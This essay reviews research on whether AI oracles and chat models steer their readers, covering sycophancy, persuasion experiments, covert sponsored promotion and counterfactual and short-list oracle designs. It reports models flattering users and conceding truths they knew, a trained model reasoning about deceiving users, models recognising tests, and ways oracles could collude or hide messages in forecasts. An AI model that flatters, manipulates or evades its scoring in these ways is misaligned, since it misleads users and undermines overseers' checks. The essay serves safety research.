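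Other measurements suggest that sycophancy can occur under less pressure. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), a language model rated conversations with GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o for agreement and flattery, and both ratings indicated sycophancy on average across 30 tasks. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports that sycophancy also varies with how people access a model, based on putting the same 1,000 prompts to four models through their chat interfaces and through the programming interfaces that developers use.

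Sycophancy tests cover only one way of steering people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) covers more, using conversations about public policy, finance and health in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. It separates a model's propensity to use manipulative techniques from the effect of those techniques on people. This is useful because a model may use such techniques and fail to change people's minds, or change their minds without using any. The paper extends tests that Google described in its model card for Gemini 3 Pro, and adds the results on propensity.

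### Selecting models by their results

The way developers choose among models can also favour steering. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied learners that could score better by changing the data they would later receive. They called this incentive hidden if a learner behaved as though it did not exist, and asked what would reveal it.

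In one test, a learner played a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lost the learner half a point in the current round and gained it a full point in the next. The experimenters set the learner to count only the current round's points, so it was supposed to defect. For an answering system, cooperating would mean giving an answer that scores slightly worse now but makes users easier to please later.

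Ordinary learners almost always defected. The experimenters then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Cooperation became common in large populations. A learner that always defects gets −0.5 points per round and one that always cooperates gets 0, so selection favours cooperators even though no learner is supposed to look ahead. A second test, in which an inaccurate prediction made the next one easier, gave similar results.

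As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved each learner to a different copy of the game after every round, so that another learner received the benefit of its cooperation. If half the learners cooperate, defectors then average 0 points and cooperators −0.5, so selection favours defectors again. Moving the learners brought cooperation down to nearly its original level in most trials, but it did not work well in a simulated news service, where selection had made users' interests change faster and further. There, only learners with accuracy above 60% exploited their influence more when selection was added.

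The experiments also qualify the earlier point that a myopic system would not give a false answer to make later questions easier, because a system whose objective covers only the current question may still behave as if later ones mattered. One common learning method cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, even though it was set to count only the current round and there was no selection among learners. A learner that is cooperating now probably also cooperated in the last round, which raises its current score. Cooperation therefore tends to coincide with good scores, and the method treated it as their cause.

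Krueger and colleagues used toy problems, but developers now have the components of the same feedback loop. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) describes how a model influences the questions it later receives, and notes that AI companies test candidate models by replaying conversations from real use. Replay offers some protection because the recorded user can't react to the candidate's new answer. Live A/B tests lack this protection because users can react, and developers select the version whose users reacted best.

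Retraining on earlier answers can have a similar effect. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical analysis of a simplified loop in which users pick the outputs they like, developers train the next model on those picks, and seeing the outputs changes what users like. If the developers use no other data, small initial biases grow until one kind of output dominates. With enough outside data, the loop settles at the same point wherever it starts.

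If users don't select the text a model is retrained on, retraining doesn't push the model in a consistent direction. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) reports that when language models learn from generated text, their political bias can grow, shrink or reverse, depending on the human data they started from. This drift may influence many readers, but it is steering only if something selects the text for its effect on them.

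### An aim that training did not specify

The approval and selection routes need a score that rises when people react in a certain way, but an inner optimiser could steer people even if no score had ever depended on their reactions. Suppose a network developed the aim of being consulted as often as possible. If accurate answers served this aim during training, it would give the same answers as an honest network and get the same score. Once deployed, it might start giving answers that make people dependent on it. Training would have favoured the process behind the network's answers because they were good at the time, without ever favouring the steering.

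The case against this route is that such an aim is unlikely to arise by chance. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that pursuing a lasting goal in a complex world takes many coordinated choices, and a network that starts with random parameters is unlikely to arrive at them. Bengio and colleagues add that a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They expect such patterns to be very rare unless training rewards them. But these arguments apply to training that doesn't depend on the consequences of answers. They are less reassuring about chat models, because rewarding approval pushes training towards answers that influence people.

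None of the experiments described here shows an inner optimiser. The closest evidence comes from Williams and colleagues, who let one of their trained models write private reasoning before it replied. This reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often showed a willingness to deceive the user for the user's own benefit. In rare cases, it stated a harmful motive openly. Williams and colleagues did not conclude that the model intended to manipulate anyone, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches its answer. Although training had not used the private reasoning, that reasoning had shifted to support whatever conduct the rewards favoured. They compared this shift to motivated reasoning in people.

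### Habit or plan?

Sycophancy may instead be a shallow habit of phrasing, which would also explain much of this evidence. Raters liked agreement, so training made it more common, and the model now agrees when a user sounds sure or upset, without needing to expect that agreeing will have any effect. The stereotype results support this explanation. Tang and colleagues suggest that models resist stereotypes better because developers trained them specifically not to endorse stereotypes, but did not similarly train them to defend a fact against a stubborn user. A system with a general plan to win approval would have less reason to treat the two cases so differently.

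Tang and colleagues also found contrary evidence. In 50–89% of the collapses they analysed, depending on the model and scenario, the written reasoning still contained the correct position. In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning identified agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but its reply left the correction out. They conclude that the model "chooses to please a user". The finding makes ignorance an unlikely explanation for most of these collapses, but conceding despite knowing the truth does not require a plan. A person can say "no trouble at all" out of habit while knowing that it was a great deal of trouble.

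A habit of phrasing that came from approval still steers people by the definition used here, because training selected it for its effect on raters. It resembles a sponsored route planner whose developers set its sentences last year. Developers can hope to remove such a habit by training against examples of it, whereas a system that plans for approval would look for another way to get it. The booking assistant learned to discourage travel when the experimenters filtered its training data and to lie when they did not. That could be a sign of planning, but these were separate rounds of training, and the training program alone may have found the tactic that worked in each.

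An experimenter could test whether a model praises users out of habit or to win approval by keeping the user's words the same and changing when the user will rate the answer. Suppose a user proudly shows the model a business plan that contains an arithmetic error. In one version, the experimenter tells the model in its instructions that the user will rate the answer immediately. In the other, the experimenter tells it that the user will rate the answer next week, after his accountant has checked the plan. A model with a habit of praise would praise the plan in both versions, and an honest model would point out the error in both. A model that chooses answers for approval would praise the plan in the first version and point out the error in the second.

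One such result would not be conclusive, because a model might have learned from human text that people mention errors when accountants are involved. The experimenter would need to vary the consequences in many unfamiliar ways and check whether the model ever gives up approval now to get more later. Bengio and colleagues also cite evidence that some models can recognise a test and adjust their behaviour. A model that planned for approval and recognised this experiment could point out the error both times and appear honest.

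## How far can answers alone change what people believe and do?

A system that steers its readers, deliberately or not, matters only as far as they respond. Critics of oracles assume that text can influence people enough for this to matter, and experiments with language models now test part of that assumption. In most of these experiments, researchers told a model what to argue for, so they measured how much text can influence people, but not whether a model would try to influence anyone without being told to.

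### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 (disagree) to 100 (agree), discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated it again. The discussions typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told the participants which kind of partner they had. A control group instead chatted with an AI about something non-political.

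The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how much each group changed average agreement, compared with the control group.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
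| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI systems moved people by about 13 points, enough to take someone from 40 to 53. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to people, depending on the group.

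Coaching didn't close the gap between the debaters and the AI. In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned and spent eight hours with a program that showed them what the AI would have written in their place. They then made about 50% more factual claims than before, but their persuasive effect rose by only one point, which could be chance.

The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when the experimenters held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Without those limits, its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI's advantage comes from the amount of information it can deliver. The restricted AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation and the unrestricted one about 37, and across all the groups the number of claims closely tracked the size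 of the persuasive effect. The coached debaters fit this explanation less well, since by the reported figures they were as persuasive as the restricted AI while making fewer than five claims per conversation.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity in earlier years. The canvassers increased the average gift by just under 7 pence over the control group, and the AI by 21 pence. The difference is large, but people may give away a pound they have just received more easily than their savings.

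Most of the effect faded. In September 2026, the researchers recontacted the participants, and 2,782 of those who had discussed policies rated them again, typically ten months after the conversation. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared when participants received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later.

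### More claims, less accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger set of experiments on what makes a model persuasive. In these experiments, 19 models argued about 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points. Telling them to concentrate on facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points. Some techniques from the study of persuasion, such as reframing an issue in moral terms, did worse than the simple instruction. Information about the individual reader added only 0.4 points on average and never more than one.

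The researchers also built a system that steers in the strict sense. They trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the reader's belief. At each turn, the system wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This increased the belief change produced by openly available models by 2.3 points. One small model rose from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points, perhaps because their candidate replies varied less.

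Greater persuasiveness tended to come with lower accuracy. Fact-checkers rated 81% of 466,769 claims as accurate. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

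False claims don't seem to make the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it said more false things but persuaded people no better. They think inaccuracy is more likely a by-product of whatever makes a model more persuasive. A rule against false statements might therefore make a system only slightly less persuasive, and it would not have stopped the cholesterol program from printing its one-sided answer.

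Readers were a poor check on accuracy in the 2026 experiments. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up (the correlation was 0.05). False claims also contributed as much as true ones to people's feeling that they had learned a lot.

The format of an oracle's answers also affects how persuasive they are. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation was 41–52% more persuasive than a single 200-word message by the same model, but the single message still moved people by about 7 points. An oracle that gave one short answer and took no follow-up questions would therefore have less influence over its readers, but still a substantial amount.

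### Assistants with an undisclosed slant

The people in those experiments knew that somebody was arguing with them, but Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, studied people who thought they were getting help. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue, and secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. A reader choosing blindly would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time.

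When an ordinary search page put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of participants chose a sponsored book. When a chatbot listed the sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% chose one, which was not reliably different from the search page. When the experimenters told the chatbot to promote the sponsored books, 61.2% chose one. The sponsored books were selected at random, so the chatbot was moving people towards books that were, on average, no better than the others.

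Only 22% of the people who used the chatbot that promoted sponsored books reported any bias. When the experimenters also told the chatbot to hide the promotion, the share who reported bias fell to about 15%, and 40.7% of participants still chose a sponsored book. That was fewer than without the instruction to hide it, but far more than with the search page.

Disclosing the promotion did not protect people much either. In another group, the experimenters warned participants in advance and labeled the promoted books "Sponsored", and 55.5% still chose one. The drop from 61.2% was small enough to be chance. At the end, participants could swap their book for a dollar. Those who had used the chatbot that promoted books kept theirs about as often as everyone else, and when they learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept them fell by only about five percentage points. They may have been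 happy with their choice, or a dollar may have been too little to make them reconsider.

An assistant can change people's attitudes without recommending anything. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues with a program that suggested how to continue their sentences. The suggestions favoured one side, and the writers' attitudes moved towards it. According to The Transmitter, most of them called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards undid the shift. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) had reported a similar effect among 1,506 people who wrote about whether social media is good for society.

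### Influence without instructions

In all of these experiments, a person chose the direction in which the model pushed, but sycophantic answers can push users in a direction nobody chose. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on posts from a web forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only cases in which the forum's members had decided that the poster was in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

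Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested what such answers do. In the most realistic one, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who talked to the sycophantic model were afterwards more convinced that they had been in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger when participants only imagined being in a conflict. It made no difference whether the researchers said that a reply came from a person or from an AI.

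Participants also preferred the answers that misled them. They trusted the sycophantic model more and were more inclined to use it again. In the preprint of this work, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), they rated its answers about 9% higher in quality.

Cheng and colleagues built the sycophantic model for the live experiment themselves, although it endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do. They measured what people intended to do, not whether anyone later apologised. They also compared flattery with answers that did not take the user's side, so some of the difference may come from those answers making people more self-critical.

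Training that rewards approval can select for flattery because of how it affects the people who rate answers, so the flattery itself may be steering. But no developer scored a model on whether users made up with their friends, so when flattery keeps a user from apologizing to a friend, that effect is a by-product of training for approval.

An answer can also influence people when no part of it is meant to persuade them. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's judgement, given without any argument. They changed their answer on about a third of the trials where the AI's judgement differed from theirs, and almost never when the two matched.

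Laboratory studies don't show how often such things happen in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Two of the researchers worked at Anthropic. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would distort a user's picture of reality, replace their value judgements, or lead them to act against their values.

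The most common severe risk, that of distorting the user's picture of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In some of these, the model confirmed a user's elaborate story of persecution. In other conversations, it wrote complete romantic messages that users seemed to send word for word. Problems were more frequent in conversations about relationships and health than in technical ones. Even a low rate affects many people when a chatbot has hundreds of millions of users.

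These figures mostly describe risk, because a transcript seldom shows what the user believed or did afterwards. But some users came back to say they regretted sending a message the model had drafted, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe risk received more approval than average. These riskier conversations also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, although the kind of user who leaves ratings may have changed over that time.

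None of this research tested a system that steered people towards an aim of its own. The persuaders and the shopping assistants followed instructions, the flattery probably came from training, and the AI that judged faces only gave its opinion. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the concern that a system with misaligned objectives might use persuasion on the people who audit it, but they did not test this. The experiments support the critics' premise that text can strongly influence people, but they don't show whether an oracle would have any reason to use that influence.

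### Does persuasion have a ceiling?

Karnofsky doubted that even a very intelligent system could predict people precisely, but Tallinn expected a true AGI to do so at least as well as humans can. The persuasion experiments partly support both views.

Persuasiveness has grown with capability, which supports Tallinn's view. In the 2025 experiments, each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues expected further increases soon and suggested that AI might overtake even elite human persuaders, which it did in the 2026 experiments.

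That trend is too shallow to lead to irresistible text. If it continued in a straight line, a model trained with a thousand times more computing power would gain less than 5 points. The trend also becomes unreliable among commercial models, where how developers trained a model mattered more than its size. Two versions of GPT-4o, probably equally large, differed by 3.5 points.

However, the trend comes from systems far weaker than a superintelligence, and today's systems seem to persuade mainly by making many claims. The gains from adding claims should run out, because a reader can absorb only so many. Current models are barely more persuasive when they have facts about the individual reader, but a superintelligence that understood people much better might learn which single argument would move a particular person. The experiments don't settle whether this is possible.

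Hackenburg's two teams also made most of the case that persuasion has a limit. In 2025, they cited influential theories of communication on which people can be persuaded only up to a point, and they doubted that many people would sit through long, fact-filled political discussions without being paid. In 2026, they added that existing attitudes and limited attention have long been obstacles to lasting, large-scale changes of opinion, and that AI doesn't obviously remove either one. They also noted that how many people see a message often matters more than how persuasive it is. Their own results partly fit this view. The AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among participants who already knew more about the issue, and most of the AI's effect was gone within months.

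Competing sources may further limit how much answers can persuade people. Participants heard one side of the argument from one partner, but voters in an election hear several sides, and each campaign may soon have its own AI. The effect may have faded partly because of what people later heard from others, although forgetting would produce the same pattern.

These limits are weaker for an oracle than for a political campaign. An oracle already has its users' attention because they came to it with a question. They usually don't know the answer, so the oracle has little prior belief to overcome, and if the question is hard enough, no rival source can answer it. The book experiment is closer to this situation than the political ones, because participants wanted a recommendation and had no firm view of most of the books. The share who chose a sponsored book more than doubled with an instruction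 to persuade. Choosing a book is not comparable with rating a policy, but the result suggests that answers can influence people much more when they are asking for guidance than when they are defending an opinion.

Karnofsky's point about unpredictability is stronger, at least against elaborate schemes. Suppose a plan works only if five particular people each do what an answer nudges them to do, and each does so 60% of the time. If their choices are independent, the plan succeeds only about 8% of the time. A system that reads each person's reaction before writing the next answer could improve those odds by adjusting its plan. An aim that depends only on averages, such as selling more of certain books, doesn't require the system to predict what any particular person will do.

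An oracle's regular users would also question it hundreds of times. It is unknown whether the effects of repeated conversations build up, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave this to future research. In their follow-up, about 2 points of the effect typically remained ten months after a participant discussed an issue with an AI.

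## Can an oracle be rewarded only for answers nobody reads?

An oracle whose score depended on what its readers did could gain by using its answers to steer them. One group of proposals removes that dependence but still has the oracle maximise its score. The best known is the counterfactual oracle, which earns a reward only when a random draw erases its answer before anyone reads it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke described this design in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), along with a second one that picks its answer from a short list. As a worst case, they assumed an arbitrarily intelligent oracle that aims only to maximize its reward and can find at least one answer that would lead its readers to give it the maximum reward. A design that is safe under these assumptions should also be safe for weaker systems.

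### Erasing the answer before scoring it

Developers could stop an oracle from profiting from its readers by ending its run, with no reward, before anyone reads the answer. But the oracle would then have no reason to give a useful answer either. The counterfactual design keeps a small chance of a reward:

1. Users ask a question whose answer a machine can check later, such as a company's share price in three months.
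2. The oracle produces its answer.
3. A random draw erases the answer with a small probability, say 1 in 100.
4. If the draw erases it, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system keeps a hidden copy, waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
5. Otherwise, the oracle's run ends with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.

The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o)

Here E is the erasure, and I_E is 1 if it happens and 0 otherwise. F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a proper scoring rule. The expected reward is therefore P(E) × the expected score given erasure.

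When I_E is 0, people can read the answer and react to it, but the reward is zero whatever they do. When I_E is 1, nobody reads the answer, so F does not depend on o. This restores the condition under which a proper scoring rule makes honesty the best policy, so the oracle does best by reporting the value it expects F to have if nobody reads the answer. Making erasure rarer shrinks every expected reward by the same factor, so the best answer stays the same, although a system that learns from its scores would learn more slowly.

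*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) shows the same thing with a diagram of two worlds, one in which people read the answer and one in which they don't. The reward depends only on the world where nobody reads the answer, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the world where people do.

Armstrong concluded in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (2019) that a simple sequence predictor could use the same scheme as a reward-maximising oracle. Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, described the scheme as ordinary machine learning in which the erased cases are the training data. The scheme is useful when developers want to keep training a predictor after its release. The predictor needs fresh outcomes because the world changes, but its own published answers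 have influenced most of them. The erased cases provide outcomes that its answers could not have affected.

*Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* makes a related proposal, which is to choose the training cases after the system has handled them. If the system cannot predict which cases will be chosen, it cannot behave well only on those. However, the erased cases show only how accurate an answer was, so training on them neither rewards nor penalises an answer for harming its readers.

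### The cost of describing an unread world

Suppose a promoter asks whether a concert will sell out. The chance is 40% if nobody publishes a forecast. If the promoter publishes a forecast p, some people buy early for fear of missing out, or wait because they see no hurry, and the chance becomes 0.3 + 0.5p, as in the petrol example. The table compares the expected Brier loss when the draw erases the forecast with the loss when people read it.

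| Announced chance | Expected loss if erased | True chance if read | Expected loss if read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.40 | 30% | 0.30 |
| 40% | 0.24 | 50% | 0.26 |
| 60% | 0.28 | 60% | 0.24 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 80% | 0.20 |

An oracle that tried to minimise its loss on published forecasts would again announce 100%. A counterfactual oracle counts its loss only when its forecast is erased, so it announces 40%.

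The drawback is that the 40% forecast becomes wrong when the promoter publishes it. Publication raises the true chance to 50%, so ticket buyers who believe the forecast underestimate the chance by ten percentage points. The oracle gets no reward from this error. Publishing a correction would change the chance again, and only a forecast of 60%, the fixed point, would still be correct after publication.

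For some questions, users want to know what would happen if nobody read the answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that a forecast of a future risk should ideally prevent the risk. Suppose a bridge has a 30% chance of failing within a year if left alone, and a warning would lead engineers to repair it and reduce the chance to 1%. A forecast of 30% would be wrong once they repaired the bridge, but a forecast of 1% would also be wrong, because they would then leave it unrepaired. The counterfactual oracle gives the 30% figure, which is what the engineers need to know.

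*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* also proposes a version that erases answers only in the model the system plans with. Users would never lose a real answer, but the forecast would depend on how well the system modelled a world without readers, and no real erased cases would exist to check it against. LawZero uses counterfactual questions for training, and Fornasiere and colleagues consider evaluating them accurately an open problem.

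Armstrong and O'Rourke used a small neural network to demonstrate the drawback of rewarding an oracle only for unread answers. The network predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. If nobody read the forecast, the companies earned between 0 and 25. If people read it, a company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned, plus 60% of the predicted figure. The network learned only from forecasts that were erased before anyone read them. Its error on those fell to zero, but its error on published forecasts did not. For example, a company that would have earned 6 on its own earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6, and the only published forecast that would have come true was 10.5.

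This experiment illustrates the drawback of the design but hardly tests its safety. The network had no way to gain from misleading readers, so the experiment does not show that erasure would restrain a system that could.

### Which questions survive?

A question suits a counterfactual oracle if someone can check the answer without having read it, and if reading the answer would not change which answer is correct. A question about next month's rainfall meets both conditions. A question about the effectiveness of a new drug meets the second, but it meets the first only if doctors test the drug after the oracle's answer is erased. Armstrong and O'Rourke stress that the quality of the answers people read depends on how well the automatic system scores the unread ones. Users must therefore be willing to run some expensive tests without the oracle's advice.

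Users also can't discuss the question with the oracle to clarify what they mean, as Armstrong noted in *Contest*. He offered $1,000 there in 2019 for good questions to ask either kind of oracle. His own example was how to choose among a million AI safety projects. The users promise that if they don't see the answer, they will fund two randomly chosen teams for a year and compare the results. They then ask which team would most consistently do better than a random rival.

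According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, the best questions for the counterfactual oracle asked what people would have achieved if they had done difficult work themselves. One entry asked it to predict the best posts on an AI research forum over a future period, assuming that nobody saw the prediction. Researchers could then read the ideas early. A program would score the oracle by how closely its predictions matched the actual posts, though the entry acknowledged that the oracle might learn to exploit the program's weaknesses. When someone asked what would happen if another AI had written some of the posts to manipulate people, the reply suggested using a research team's private forum instead.

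### How other answers bring influence back

Suppose the draw erases the concert forecast and the promoter, who still wants one, asks a second oracle of the same kind. People will probably read the second forecast, and how they respond will affect the first oracle's score. If the second forecast is likely to be 40%, the first oracle's best answer is about 50%. If users would ask again after every erasure, the best first answer moves towards 60%, the forecast that comes true because people read it. The first answer then no longer predicts what would happen if nobody read a forecast.

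The problem is worse if the two oracles maximise a combined reward. The second would announce 100%, raising the chance of a sell-out to 80% and reducing the first one's expected loss from 0.25 to 0.16. The second risks little, because there is only a 1% chance that the draw will erase its false answer and the automatic system will score it. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore tell users not to ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure.

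Competing organisations could cause the same problem even if nobody asks twice. If ten firms each run an oracle and independently erase 1% of its answers, whenever one firm's answer is erased there is a 91% chance that people read all nine others. One commenter on Dai's post feared that such oracles would learn from one another and eventually make manipulative predictions. Dai found this plausible but asked for a more specific example. The firms could use the same random draw to erase all their answers together, but competitors might not agree to this.

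One contest entry exposed another weakness. It asked the oracle to predict the most useful message that its users would write to their past selves a week later if the oracle stayed silent. If a hostile AI took control during that week, the most accurate answer would be whatever message that AI would write to help itself. The oracle would then give its users text chosen to steer them, even though it was only predicting accurately.

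If people in that future week were also consulting oracles about later weeks, a message could travel back from much further ahead, passed from one forecast to the one before it. Armstrong awarded the entrant $150 for finding this flaw. Participants in the discussion suggested that after each erasure, people should stop using oracles for the period the erased forecast covers, with insurance to compensate the clients. This would stop messages from passing between forecasts, but a hostile AI that arose within a single forecast period could still send one. To do so, it would have to accept some loss in a world where nobody reads the message in order to gain power in one where people do.

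### Choosing from a list written in advance

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the short-list or "low-bandwidth" oracle, can only pick an answer from a list that people wrote beforehand. People always read its answer, and its reward depends on what happens afterwards.

An oracle that picks from a list of 1,000 answers can convey about 10 bits, as much as ten yes-or-no answers. With 100 characters of free text, using only 26 letters and the space, it could convey about 475 bits. With a short list, people can read every possible answer in advance and remove any that look dangerous, and the oracle can't compose an argument for a particular reader.

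This limits how much the oracle can do with a single answer, but the oracle still has an incentive to steer its users. The cholesterol program could mislead its patient with only three possible answers, which is less than two bits of information.

An oracle can also influence the outcome when it may only choose from a harmless-looking list of answers. Suppose it picks one of 1,000 companies and earns a reward if that company's shares perform best over the next week. With no forecast, company A has a 60% chance of coming first and tiny company C has a 2% chance. Naming A would raise A's chance to 65%, but naming C would attract enough buyers to raise C's chance to 90%. So the oracle names C and largely causes the result it predicted.

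Armstrong and O'Rourke consider this the worst kind of question for a short-list oracle. They recommend questions whose answer doesn't depend on being known, or whose best answer would be the same if the oracle had stayed silent. To recognise such questions, users need some idea of how people would react to each answer on the list.

A short list can still be useful for questions that are hard to score. To choose a research project, for example, users could fund the oracle's choice and a random one, then reward the oracle according to how much better they judge its choice to be. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow this judgement to be entirely subjective. But a subjective judgement makes approval part of the objective again, so the oracle might choose a project that would impress the judges over one that would produce better research.

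Combining short answers can also defeat the purpose of the limit. If people trust only messages of up to 5 bits, they might ask two oracles for half of a 10-bit answer each. They would have checked 32 possible messages from each oracle, but the two halves can combine into 1,024 different messages. If nobody can score the first half until the second arrives, both oracles may gain by completing a dangerous message. Users can avoid this by splitting the question into parts and scoring each answer before asking for the next.

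Making forecasters compete, as Hudson proposes, reduces the incentive to influence users, because a forecaster gains nothing by steering them to an option that is easier to predict. The list of options still has to be detailed enough. In Hudson's example, a professor chooses only a restaurant, so a forecast can still influence which dish he orders. More detail makes the list longer, but users can search it by repeatedly comparing one half with the other, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 options.

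### Counting only the present question

Both designs by Armstrong and O'Rourke need a myopic objective, which counts only the score on the current question. Otherwise, a short-list oracle could give a series of individually harmless answers that are dangerous together.

The counterfactual oracle also needs this restriction. Suppose it maximises its total reward over many questions. Announcing a 100% chance that the concert will sell out adds 0.36 to its loss if the draw erases the answer. With a 1% chance of erasure, that adds 0.0036 to its expected loss. If people read the false forecast and therefore ask ten later questions that are each 0.16 easier to predict, the expected gain is about 0.016. The oracle earns nothing for answers that people read, but the lie still raises its expected total reward because it would score better on any of the later answers that are erased.

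A myopic objective removes this gain. But a myopic oracle, like the bank forecaster, could still gain by influencing the event it is forecasting now, so its objective must also leave out that influence, as the erasure rule does.

Developers can easily write a myopic objective, but training on it may not produce a myopic system. Ofer, a commenter on Dai's post, described a simple training method that leaves a system unchanged when it succeeds at a task and randomises all its parameters when it fails. Each update depends only on the latest task, yet in the long run the method favours systems that arrange to succeed at future tasks, because those systems survive.

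Dai replied that gradually adjusting a system's parameters should work differently, since it moves the system away from sacrificing accuracy now to make later questions easier. Another commenter added that most common training methods are known to optimise for each task separately, at least roughly. This is reassuring but not a guarantee, because in experiments by Krueger and colleagues, one common method sometimes favoured future rewards even though its objective excluded them.

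### Would a trained oracle follow the rule?

Dai objected to Armstrong and O'Rourke's claim that their designs are "both safe and useful", because an oracle may not come to care about exactly what its developers reward. Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, raised the related concern that the oracle might find a way to influence the physical machine that calculates its score. Dai answered that there would be little to exploit if the machine only stored the answer and measured how far it was from an independently recorded outcome.

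Dai then pointed out that a system that aims to be accurate and one that aims for a high number from the scoring machine would behave identically in training if neither could tamper with the machine. Even the system that aims to be accurate might try to change the outcome to match its answer. Developers need a system that minimises its error while treating the outcome as something it can't affect, and Dai called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent".

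This objection is strongest against the system Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed, a superintelligence that already pursues reward by any available means. Their proof shows which answer earns such a system the most reward, provided it can't influence the draw or the scoring machine. Another commenter pointed out that adjusting parameters gradually would not itself favour tampering. A predictor trained that way is dangerous mainly if it develops an inner optimiser, which the erasure rule does nothing to prevent.

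### Answering with a range

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to the counterfactual question. Someone who asks a question expects to read the answer, so an answer that assumes she won't "describes the wrong world". This objection matters only when reading the answer changes the outcome. Even then, the bridge engineers would want to know what would happen if nobody read the answer, but the concert promoter needs to know what will happen after people have seen the forecast.

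Heitzig accepts that answers influence people and tries to remove the oracle's choice among self-fulfilling forecasts. Instead of a single number, the oracle reports a range determined by a rule fixed in advance. The range must remain correct even if readers narrow it down and act on any part of it.

In the simplest case, the range runs from what the chance would be if the oracle gave no answer to the fixed point that people would reach by repeatedly updating the forecast. For the concert, repeated updating gives 40%, 50%, 55% and so on towards 60%, so the oracle reports 40–60%. If people react to a range no more extremely than they would to the individual numbers in it, the true chance is between 50% and 60%, and the report is correct. This simple form requires the true chance to rise smoothly, or at least never fall, as the forecast rises.

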